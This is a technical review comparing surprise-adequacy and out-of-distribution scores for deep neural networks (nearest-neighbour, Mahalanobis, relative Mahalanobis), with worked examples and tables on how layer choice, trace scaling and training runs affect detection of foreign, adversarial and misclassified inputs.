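With 50,000 training digits split evenly over ten classes, scoring one new digit takes about 5,000 comparisons to find the reference trace and about 45,000 more to find that trace's nearest neighbour in another class. A test set of 10,000 digits needs 500 million comparisons, ten times as many as LSA needs. The number of comparisons grows with the size of the training set times the size of the test set.

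In the original formula, the second distance depends only on the reference trace, so a program can store it and reuse it for other inputs with the same reference. The repaired ratio does not allow this reuse, because each new input needs its own search through the other classes.

Weiss and Tonella needed 1,060 seconds to order an MNIST test set by DSA, compared with 152 seconds for LSA and about one second for scores computed from the network's output probabilities. They calculate that eight parallel threads, each handling 32 inputs against 60,000 traces of 1,600 neurons, could need 98.3 gigabytes of memory at peak. Using faster code and only a sample of the training set considerably reduces the time and memory needed.

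### Nearest neighbours without the class ratio

Researchers working on out-of-distribution detection use a simpler relative of DSA. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take the trace from the last hidden layer, scale it to length 1, and measure the distance to its $k$-th nearest training trace, whatever the class:

$$r_k(x)=\left\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\right\rVert,\qquad z(x)=\frac{\alpha(x)}{\lVert\alpha(x)\rVert}$$

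Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the scaled training traces. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the input as out-of-distribution. Sun and colleagues present their work as the first study of nearest-neighbour distance for this task, although Weiss and colleagues had used DSA to detect corrupted digits a year earlier.

Without the class ratio, and with $k=1$, the example input at (1,2) scores 2 and the one at (3,0) scores 1, which reverses the repaired ratio's order. The unscaled order is better for finding foreign inputs, because (1,2) is far from all the training activations, while the repaired ratio's order is better for finding mistakes. The original DSA cannot separate the two inputs for either purpose.

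Scaling the traces to unit length turned out to be essential, because familiar images tend to produce longer traces than foreign ones, and two long traces can be far apart just because of their length. Suppose a training trace is (10,0), a familiar new trace is (18,0) and a foreign one is (4,3). Before scaling, the familiar trace is 8 away from the training trace and the foreign one is only 6.7 away. After scaling, the familiar trace coincides with the training trace, and the foreign one is 0.63 away.

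Sun and colleagues measured the effect on a network trained on ImageNet with a contrastive objective, which pulls images of the same class together. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With scaling, 38% of foreign images also passed. Going by the improvement they report, the figure without scaling was about 99%, which is worse than the 95% that a random score would let through. DSA uses unscaled traces. Its second distance does not help in the example, because both new inputs share the same reference trace. DSA's good results on MNIST show that the problem is not universal, but scaling would be easy to try.

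Using the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour makes the score less sensitive to stray traces. Adding the stray trace at (1,1.9) lowers the score of (1,2) from 2 to 0.1 with $k=1$, but only from 2.24 to 2 with $k=2$. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1000$ for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well.

With ordinarily trained networks, the nearest-neighbour score let through 29% of foreign images on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for the highest class probability. On ImageNet the averages were 55% and 67%, but the nearest-neighbour results varied widely, from 11% for pictures of textures to 78% for pictures of places, where the class probability did slightly better at 74%. With a library built for fast neighbour search, the method was still fast, taking 10.3 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph, against 7.0 for the class probability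 alone.

Later comparisons mostly use OpenOOD, a benchmark that runs many detectors under the same conditions. It separates "near" foreign images, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that the nearest-neighbour score performed best in OpenOOD's evaluation among methods that leave the trained network unchanged, and that its own combined method outperforms the nearest-neighbour score in most cases.

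Whether the nearest-neighbour score ranks first depends on the data. In the results that *RankOOD* (2025) lists, it missed 27% of far images, against 35% for the highest class probability, but it missed more near images, 60% against 55%. *OODD* (2025) gives the same nearest-neighbour figures for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. For the full 1,000 classes, it gives an AUC-ROC of 0.90 on far images and 0.71 on near ones. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-100, where *BootOOD* (2025) reports 0.83 and 0.80. A plausible reason is that near images produce traces that lie among the training traces, so distance alone does not separate them well.

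Some newer work uses the classes again. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) works with the logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities. It finds the distance to the $k$-th neighbour within each class, then subtracts the average of the other distances from the smallest one. In the two-neuron example with $k=1$, the result is −1.6 for (1,2) and −1.0 for (3,0), so the input between the classes again looks more suspicious.

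The choice between nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance is also unsettled. Nearest neighbours did better in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, with 29% against 38% on CIFAR-10 (lower is better). *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which gives the same ranking of inputs as the distance between scaled traces, but according to its subtitle a "multi-scale" Mahalanobis score wins.

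## Scoring novelty by Mahalanobis distance

LSA and DSA compare a new input with stored training traces one at a time. Mahalanobis-distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) needs only two summaries of those traces, their mean and their covariance matrix. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* because LSA was too slow for a driving project at Hyundai Motor. Kim and Yoo (2020) proposed the same score in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, taking the idea from work on out-of-distribution detection.

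With $\mu$ for the mean of the training traces and $S$ for their covariance matrix, the score is

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x)=\sqrt{(\alpha(x)-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(\alpha(x)-\mu)}$$

For a single neuron, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the new activation and the mean of the training activations. The four training activations used to illustrate LSA (0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2) have a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.129, so a new activation of 1.5 scores 3.5.

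With more neurons, the inverse matrix also accounts for correlation. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. New traces at (1,1) and (1,−1) are both a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the mean, but (1,−1) breaks the usual pattern. The training variance is 1.9 in the direction of (1,1) and only 0.1 in the direction of (1,−1). MDSA divides the squared distance, 2, by the variance in that direction and takes the square root, which gives 1.03 for (1,1) and 4.47 for (1,−1).

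Unlike DSA, MDSA stays the same if one neuron's activations all become ten times larger, since the covariance matrix changes along with them.

### The link to density

MDSA is closely related to the density of a single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$ over $d$ neurons, the negative log density is

$$-\log f(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MDSA}(x)^2+\tfrac12\log\det S+\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

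The last two terms do not depend on the input, so ranking inputs by MDSA is the same as ranking them by LSA with one Gaussian in place of the kernel density estimate. In the example, the Gaussian's density is about 13,000 times as high at (1,1) as at (1,−1). Weiss and Tonella therefore treat MDSA, despite its name, as an alternative to the likelihood-based score.

The match does not hold between classes if each class has its own covariance matrix, because the middle term then differs. For example, one neuron might have a standard deviation of 1 for images of "1" and 10 for images of "8". An image two standard deviations from its class mean scores 2 in either class, but the density for the "8" is ten times lower. MDSA measures how unusual an image is for its class, so it does not tend to give lower scores to classes with tightly packed traces, as LSA does.

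MDSA also has an interpretable scale, unlike LSA. If the mean and covariance come from a set of training traces, the squared distances of those traces average exactly $d$, whatever their distribution. A typical score is therefore about 8 in a layer of 64 neurons and about 32 in a layer of 1,024.

Some work leaves out the square root when computing Mahalanobis distance. For a question-answering network with traces of 3,200 values, Kim and Yoo report average scores of 3,723 for correct answers and 3,971 for wrong ones. These look like squared distances, because ordinary ones would be nearer 57, the square root of 3,200. Leaving out the root does not change the ranking of inputs.

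### A missing inverse

In the 2023 journal article, Kim and colleagues print the MDSA formula with the covariance matrix where its inverse should be. Applied literally, the formula gives 1.95 for (1,1) and 0.45 for (1,−1). This reverses the correct order, because the formula multiplies by the variance in each direction instead of dividing by it, so a trace that breaks the pattern of the training data would get a low score and look familiar.

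This slip in the formula is not evidence of a mistake in the code. The same article includes a matrix inversion in the computation needed for the score, and both 2020 papers print the inverse.

Anyone who implements the score from the 2023 article can catch the error by averaging the squared distances of the training traces. With two neurons, the average should be 2, but the misprinted formula gives 3.62 in the example.

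### What the inverse costs and what it needs

A program computes the covariance matrix and its inverse once. Scoring each input then takes about $d^2$ multiplications for a layer of $d$ neurons, or about 16,000 for 128 neurons, regardless of the size of the training set. In the Hyundai project, this made MDSA more than a hundred times faster than LSA.

For $N$ training traces of $d$ values each, Kim and colleagues estimate that the preparation takes about $Nd^2+d^{2.373}$ steps, where the first term is for computing the covariance matrix and the second is for inverting it. They expect the inversion to take most of the steps, reasoning that a trace usually has far more values than there are training inputs. But their own digit classifier has 50,000 training images and only 128 neurons in the chosen layer, so by their formula computing the covariance matrix takes about 8,000 times as many steps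 as inverting it.

MDSA is poorly suited to a layer with more neurons than training inputs because, as with LSA, the covariance matrix has an inverse only if there are more traces than neurons and the traces vary in every direction.

Using one covariance matrix per class makes the condition stricter, because each class then needs enough traces of its own. LSA failed on a 10% sample of CIFAR-100, which had about 50 traces per class for 64 neurons. Kim and colleagues still got MDSA scores from this sample, but the rank correlation between these and the scores from the full training set was only 0.64 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). With 30% of the data, the correlation rose to 0.96. On the three image datasets with ten classes, 10% of the data was enough for a correlation of 0.98 or more.

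The covariance matrix for 50 traces and 64 neurons has no ordinary inverse, so the scores at 10% must rest on a substitute or on rounding errors. The choice of substitute greatly affects the score. In the earlier example of two perfectly correlated neurons, suppose a new trace lies directly beside the mean, at a distance of 1 from the line of training traces. A pseudo-inverse ignores directions in which the training traces do not vary, so the new trace scores 0. Adding 0.01 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as in the repair for LSA, gives a score of 10, and adding 0.001 gives 32. A tester should check which substitute the software uses, because a pseudo-inverse hides the kind of novelty that the score is meant to detect.

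Memory is less of a problem. In Weiss and Tonella's digit experiments, the training traces contain 96 million numbers (60,000 images times 1,600 neurons), while a covariance matrix holds 2.56 million. They point out that a program could update the matrix as the traces come in, without storing them all.

### One Gaussian per class, or several

A single mean can be misleading when the traces form groups. Suppose 7s written with a crossbar produce activations near 0 in some neuron, 7s written without one produce activations near 10, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are equally large, the class mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 5.1. A new image with an activation of 5 then scores 0, the lowest possible, although almost no training image has an activation near 5. An ordinary 7 with an activation of 10 scores 0.98.

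Fitting one Gaussian per predicted class, which is the default in the 2023 article, separates the 7s from the other digits but does not separate the two kinds of 7. Kim and Yoo (2021) proposed two further variants in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, after finding a language network whose traces formed subgroups within one label:

- Multimodal MDSA sorts the training traces into $k$ clusters with the k-means algorithm and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the cluster nearest the new trace.
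- Multimodal LSA fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians with their own means and covariance matrices, and takes the negative log of its density.

With two clusters in the example, the new image at 5 scores 5 and the ordinary 7 scores 0.

Clustering adds a new setting, the number of clusters, and Kim and Yoo pick the number with the highest average silhouette. For each trace, let $A$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $B$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is $(B-A)/\max(A,B)$, so it is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart.

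The more flexible versions did not do better when Weiss and Tonella used these scores to find misclassified inputs. They applied all three versions within each predicted class and averaged the results over 100 trained networks. The table gives their results on ordinary test sets, measured by how early the misclassified inputs come in the ranking. Higher is better, and a random order gets about 50%.

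| Test set | One Gaussian per class | Mixture per class | Clusters per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 89.9% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 64.3% | 64.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 52.7% | 51.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 65.8% | 56.0% | 60.4% |

On corrupted versions of the four test sets, the clusters again did worse than one Gaussian on all four, and the mixture did better only on the digits. One likely reason is that splitting a class leaves fewer traces for estimating each covariance matrix. K-means also groups traces by Euclidean distance, so it may split a long, narrow group that a single Gaussian would describe well.

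*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fits Gaussians to the activations of RoBERTa, a language model, to detect linguistic anomalies. It similarly found that mixtures of up to 16 Gaussians raised accuracy only slightly. Modelling the correlations between neurons helped much more. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), which describes the same experiments, reports an accuracy of 0.830 with the full covariance matrix and 0.755 with a diagonal one. A diagonal matrix ignores correlation, so it would give (1,1) and (1,−1) the same score.

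The case for using several clusters is stronger when the groups are clearly visible. Kim and Yoo conclude that multimodal scores can work better for labelling the words in a sentence, while one Gaussian is enough for classifying whole texts.

### How far the three scores agree

Kim and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each pair of scores on the same inputs. DSA is not defined for Dave-2 and Chauffeur, which are steering networks.

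| Dataset or network | LSA and MDSA | LSA and DSA | DSA and MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Dave-2 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Chauffeur | 0.88 | – | – |

It makes sense that LSA and MDSA agree, because both depend on Mahalanobis distances. LSA uses the distances from the new trace to all the training traces, because Scott's rule uses the covariance matrix, while MDSA uses only the distance to their mean. With many neurons, LSA's wide kernels smooth out much of the detail that could make the two scores differ. In the Hyundai project, the correlation between the two was above 0.98 for every type of object.

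DSA does not use the covariance matrix, and on CIFAR-10 it ranks the inputs almost independently of the other two measures. It also differs from them in detecting adversarial examples. The table gives AUC-ROC values from the same article for one layer of 128 neurons, without the variance filter.

| Dataset and attack | LSA | MDSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM-B | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
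| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

On CIFAR-10, LSA and MDSA detect nearly every BIM-B image but do no better than chance against Carlini–Wagner, while DSA does better on Carlini–Wagner than on BIM-B. A tester who expects both attacks would benefit from combining DSA with LSA or MDSA. On MNIST, MDSA detects both attacks better than LSA does, so it does more than approximate LSA with less computation.

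Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it requires the least computation. It is a reasonable replacement for LSA, but the CIFAR-10 results show that it cannot replace DSA.

### The same distance in out-of-distribution detection

Researchers were using the Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs two years before MDSA. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all classes. Their score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, regardless of which class the network predicts.

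A shared covariance matrix needs far less data per class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and the last hidden layer of a modern classifier may have 1,024 neurons, so a separate matrix for each class would be barely invertible and very noisy. But sharing a matrix assumes that all classes spread out in the same way.

Lee and colleagues justify that assumption by the form of the network's last layer. Suppose the traces of each class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $S$. The log density of every class then contains the same term, $-\tfrac12\alpha^{\top}S^{-1}\alpha$, which cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. What remains is

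$$P(c\mid\alpha)=\frac{\exp(w_c^{\top}\alpha+b_c)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^{\top}\alpha+b_k)},\qquad w_c=S^{-1}\mu_c$$

where $b_c$ depends on the class but not on the trace. A softmax layer, the usual last layer of a classifier, computes its probabilities with the same formula. The argument runs in one direction only, though. Gaussian classes lead to a softmax, but a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian classes, and Lee and colleagues claim only that its traces "might" follow them.

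Class probabilities can miss foreign inputs because the term that cancels in the derivation is the one that grows as a trace moves away from all the classes. For example, with one neuron and two equally common classes whose means are −2 and 2 and whose variance is 1, a trace at 2 is typical of its class and has a class probability of 0.9997. A trace at 20 resembles neither class, but its class probability is even closer to 1. Its Mahalanobis distance from the nearer class mean is 18, which shows that it is foreign.

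To test the idea, Lee and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean, which was about as accurate as the network's own softmax. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect images of house numbers as foreign. The table gives the share of foreign images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, so lower is better.

| Score | Foreign images let through |
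|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 67.5% |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 45.5% |
| With altered input | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 8.5% |
| With both additions | 3.6% |

In the version with altered input, the program first changes each pixel slightly to bring the trace closer to the nearest class. This widens the gap between familiar and foreign images. In the version with several layers, a small classifier learns how much weight to give each layer's distance. MDSA uses neither addition, so 45.5% is a better guide to its performance than 3.6%. The plain distance also did worse than ODIN, an earlier detector that alters the input similarly and let through 13.5%.

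### Why the distance fails on inputs close to the training data

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) shows that images from another dataset are much harder to detect when they resemble the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUC-ROC of only 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the highest class probability.

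To find the reason, they split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions. In the two-neuron example, (1,−1) gets its entire squared distance, 2/0.1 = 20, from one direction. The CIFAR-10 images stood out only in the 120 directions in which the training traces vary most. In all the other directions, they were about as far from the mean as familiar images. But the Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction, so the uninformative directions get the same weight as the useful ones.

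Directions in which an image is ordinary can hide a clear signal. Suppose a foreign image lies five standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one direction and is ordinary in 1,000 others. The unusual direction adds 25 to the squared distance. If the traces are Gaussian, the ordinary directions add about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45 across images, so the extra 25 is too small to stand out. With only ten ordinary directions, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 and the image would be easy to detect.

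The repair, which Ren and colleagues call the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training traces without regard to class, and subtract the squared distance to it from the squared distance to each class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x)=\min_c\,\mathrm{MD}_c(x)-\mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

$\mathrm{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$, and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to the background. Subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ removes almost all of the contribution from directions in which the classes do not differ, because the two Gaussians are nearly the same there, and keeps most of the signal in directions where the classes differ. If two classes have means of 0 and 10 and each has a variance of 1, the background has a mean of 5 and a variance of 26. A foreign trace at 5 then contributes 25 − 0 = 25, and a familiar one at 10 contributes 0 − 0.96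 = −0.96.

These are AUC-ROC values for several tasks with closely related foreign inputs. CLINC is a set of requests to a digital assistant, and BERT is a language model.

| Network and task | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-100, foreign CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, foreign CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Trained on DNA sequences | 0.53 | 0.69 |
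| BERT before fine-tuning, CLINC | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| BERT after fine-tuning, CLINC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, foreign CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The gain largely disappears in the last two rows. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning, which trains a general-purpose network further on the task, removes most of the directions that do not help distinguish classes. This does not always happen. On DNA sequences, the relative distance still scored higher after fine-tuning, with 0.72 against 0.56.

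The plain distance can also become less able to detect novel inputs as the network's accuracy improves. During training on DNA sequences, the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUC-ROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative distance improved with the accuracy and then levelled off.

Subtracting the background distance can hide how unusual an input is. If a foreign input is 30 standard deviations out in a direction where the classes do not differ, that adds 900 to both distances, and the subtraction removes it. The relative distance therefore suits foreign inputs that resemble the training data but can miss much stranger ones. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative distance's advantage shrinks in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. For example, a covariance matrix for 1,024 neurons has 524,800 separate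 entries.

### Long and short traces

The plain distance also works much better for some networks than for others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a collection of photographs screened to exclude the training classes. The distance failed to flag 58% of these photographs as novel when used with a SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy, but only 31% when used with a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy.

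They trace the difference to the length of the activation traces. If each class were Gaussian with the shared covariance, all traces of a class would have nearly the same length in 1,024 dimensions. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths vary far more, both between and within classes. In the vision transformer, the lengths vary about as much as the Gaussian model predicts.

A shared covariance matrix gives misleading scores when some classes vary more than others. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 1 for class A and 5 for class B. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is the average of 1 and 25, or 13, and the shared standard deviation is 3.6. A foreign trace at a distance of 4 from the mean of class A is very unusual for that class, but it scores only 1.1. This is lower than the 2.8 given to a familiar trace at a distance of 10 from the mean of class B, which is ordinary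 for that class.

In the SwinV2 network, Mahalanobis distance gave short traces low scores and long traces high ones, whether the image was familiar or foreign. Many foreign images produce short traces, so they passed as familiar. These include plain black or single-coloured images, which cause little activity in the network. The distance failed 10 of 17 tests with such artificial images, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images as familiar.

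Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every trace to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. Sun and colleagues had found the same step essential for nearest neighbours. After scaling, the SwinV2 network failed none of the 17 tests, and the differences in variance between its classes fell by about half. The table gives the share of foreign images wrongly accepted, averaged over five collections.

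| Network | Plain | Plain, scaled | Relative | Relative, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Scaling improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization. Their trace lengths were already regular, so scaling had little to correct, and it removed whatever information the length contained.

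On average, the scaled distance also beat the nearest-neighbour score, which let through 48.9%, and the highest class probability, which let through 52.7%. Sun and colleagues had found that the nearest-neighbour score did better than the Mahalanobis distance, but their nearest-neighbour score used scaled traces.

When MDSA uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, differences in trace length between classes matter less because each class has its own scale, but differences within a class remain a problem. Scaling the traces first takes one extra line of code. It gave worse results for three networks, so it is worth comparing scaled and unscaled traces on a small labelled sample.

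## How much the scores depend on layer, training run and sample size

A surprise score depends on the layer the tester chooses, how much of the training set is used for comparison, and the random weights from which training started. Any of the three can change the results more than switching to a different surprise score does.

### From almost perfect to worse than chance

Kim and colleagues computed LSA and DSA for each of four layers of their 2018 digit network. The table gives the AUC-ROC for detecting two kinds of adversarial image. The pooling layer keeps only the strongest activation in each small patch of the layer before it.

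| Layer | LSA, BIM-A | LSA, Carlini–Wagner | DSA, BIM-A | DSA, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation layer | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Second activation layer | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Pooling layer | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.817 | 0.380 | 0.994 | 0.991 |

DSA hardly changes with the layer, but LSA does. When computed on the first layer, LSA detects nearly every Carlini–Wagner adversarial image, while on the last hidden layer it does worse than chance.

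At an AUC of 0.38, a random ordinary image scores higher than a random adversarial one 62% of the time, so a tester who checked the most surprising images first would find fewer adversarial ones than by picking at random. Checking the least surprising images first would help, but only a tester who knew about the attack would have reason to do that.

The detector's fall below 0.5 is odd, since Kim and colleagues trained it on both kinds of image and it could have learned the reversed order. This probably happened because logistic regression uses the groups' average scores to decide whether high scores indicate adversarial or ordinary images, while AUC-ROC depends on the order of the scores. For example, if ordinary images score 3, 4 and 5 and adversarial ones score 1, 2 and 30, the adversarial average is higher (11 against 4), so the classifier learns that high scores indicate adversarial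 images. But the adversarial image has the higher score in only three of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC-ROC of 0.33. The real scores may well follow this pattern, because Kim and colleagues report that the two groups' curves of sorted scores cross.

The early layers probably do so well because they are close to the pixels. MNIST digits have plain backgrounds, so even faint changes to the image produce activations that ordinary digits do not. By the last hidden layer, the attack has moved the trace towards the wrong class, where it can look like an ordinary member of that class. If this is right, LSA in the first layer detects that an image has been altered, not that the network has misclassified it, and may be of little use for finding sloppy but unaltered digits. The layer comparisons by Kim and colleagues use only adversarial images, so they cannot show which layer is best for natural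 errors.

### No layer is best for every attack

On CIFAR-10, the best layer for LSA depends on the attack. These are the AUC-ROC values for five of the eleven layers that Kim and colleagues tested:

| Layer | FGSM | BIM-B | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation layer | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| First pooling layer | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Fourth activation layer | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
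| Third pooling layer | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Deepest layer | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

In the deepest layers, LSA was almost perfect against BIM-B but poor against FGSM. On the same network, DSA's deepest layer was its best against three of the five attacks. Kim and colleagues concluded in 2018 that DSA benefits from a deeper layer, but they found no clear evidence either way for LSA.

Kim and colleagues dropped the claim about DSA in 2023, after testing more networks and adding MDSA. The deepest layer was best in only 17 of their 57 combinations of score, network and attack. Even 17 may overstate the advantage of the deepest layer, because the digit network has just three activation layers, so its deepest would come first a third of the time by chance. Of the 736 AUC-ROC values they computed across all layers, 15 were below 0.5 and 11 were perfect.

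For the CIFAR-10 network in 2018, the inventors used the sixth activation layer to relate LSA to accuracy, the third to compute surprise coverage and the fifth for retraining. In 2023, they set one default layer for each network and used it in every experiment except the layer comparison.

### Choosing the layer with hindsight

For LSA on CIFAR-10, choosing the best layer for each of the five attacks gives an average AUC-ROC of 0.84, but a tester could achieve that only by knowing the attack in advance. A tester who tuned the layer on BIM-B would choose the third pooling layer, which has an AUC-ROC of 0.998 against BIM-B but averages only 0.60 against the other four attacks.

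A fairer calculation is possible from the published values. For each attack, one can choose the layer that performs best on average against the other four attacks, then check how well it performs against the attack left out.

| How the layer is chosen | LSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each attack, with hindsight | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Best layer on the other four attacks | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The two scores look about equally good when the layer is chosen with hindsight, but DSA is far ahead when the layer is chosen on known attacks. LSA then scores 0.71, below its average of 0.74 over all eleven layers, so tuning its layer on known attacks was slightly worse than picking one at random. Five attacks on one network are a small sample, but they are enough to show how much choosing the layer with hindsight can raise a score.

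### One hundred copies of a network

Training the same network design twice on the same data gives different weights, because the initial weights are random and many networks also use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The two networks may be equally accurate and still produce different traces for the same image.

Weiss and colleagues measured how this affects surprise scores, using the 100 copies of an MNIST classifier they trained for their replication. They also reviewed the papers that cited the 2018 paper and found that 15 of the 83 valid ones used surprise adequacy in their own experiments, often as a baseline that a new method outperformed.

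For each network, they measured how well the scores separate ordinary test images from adversarial (FGSM) or realistically corrupted versions, using both correctly and incorrectly classified images.

| Altered images | Score | Mean AUC-ROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.008 |
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.924 | 0.014 |
| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.003 |
| Corrupted | LSA | 0.779 | 0.008 |

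The means support the original claim that both scores can detect altered images. LSA's 0.92 is close to the 0.93 that Kim and colleagues reported for FGSM in the last hidden layer. But the replication covers only one of the five original attacks and omits Carlini–Wagner, on which LSA had failed.

LSA was less stable than DSA. Its AUC-ROC on adversarial images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across networks, a difference of 0.081. On corrupted images, LSA's range was 0.037, compared with 0.014 for DSA.

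A standard deviation of 0.014 means that two teams that each train one network and run the same LSA experiment will typically get results about 0.02 apart. Some published improvements are no larger. In the 2023 article, for example, dropping almost half the neurons raised LSA's AUC-ROC against FGSM from 0.90 to 0.92. That result comes from a single trained network, so even if the gain is real there, it may not appear in another.

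Some of the variation on adversarial images may come from the attack. FGSM uses the network's weights, so each of the 100 networks was tested on a different set of adversarial images. On the realistic corruptions, which do not depend on the network, LSA varied less than on adversarial images but still more than twice as much as DSA.

Weiss and colleagues also tried several bandwidths for LSA's density estimate. The choice changed both the average AUC-ROC and its spread across the networks. Scott's rule, the default, gave good results and low instability, so a tester can expect the range of 0.081 with a sensible bandwidth, but a badly chosen one can widen it.

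One recommendation is to compute likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) on several independently trained networks and average the results. This works well for a researcher who wants to know how good LSA is for a certain network design. It is less useful to a tester checking the one network a company is about to release, because the other networks have different weights and may fail on different images.

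The experiment also doesn't show whether the networks rank individual images similarly. Two networks can both reach an AUC-ROC of 0.92 but rank different adversarial images as most surprising. A tester who labels the 100 most surprising images might therefore get a different set after retraining.

All of these results come from one small, clean dataset. Weiss and colleagues point out that a single example is enough to prove that LSA can be sensitive to the training run, but it doesn't prove that LSA is usually less stable than DSA. They leave that question to further experiments. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each dataset in their 2022 study, but they did so to compare ways of ordering tests.

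### Other networks, same data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of selecting tests on 13 networks in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They used each method to pick 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs, then counted the network's mistakes on those inputs. They ran LSA and DSA only once per setting, reasoning that these scores are deterministic. The scores are deterministic once the weights are fixed, but running them only once leaves out the variation between training runs.

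The study does include several network designs trained for the same task, including four steering networks tested on the same 5,614 road images. These networks predict an angle instead of a class, so Zhang and colleagues counted a prediction as a mistake if it was off by more than a threshold, and averaged the counts over thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. The table gives the average number of mistakes among the selected images, which numbered 125 on average.

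| Steering network | Random selection | Highest LSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dave2V1 | 41.8 | 65.2 |
| Dave2V2 | 38.7 | 72.0 |
| Dave2V3 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| Epoch | 27.3 | 17.2 |

LSA found 86% more mistakes than random selection on one network and 37% fewer on another. The difference could come from the network design, the training run or the layer, and the article refers readers to an online repository for the choice of layer. LSA also did worse than random selection on ordinary film reviews for all four language networks. For one of them, a transformer, it found 8.5 mistakes, against 18 for random selection. When half the reviews were corrupted, LSA found 72 mistakes for the same network, against 35 for random selection.

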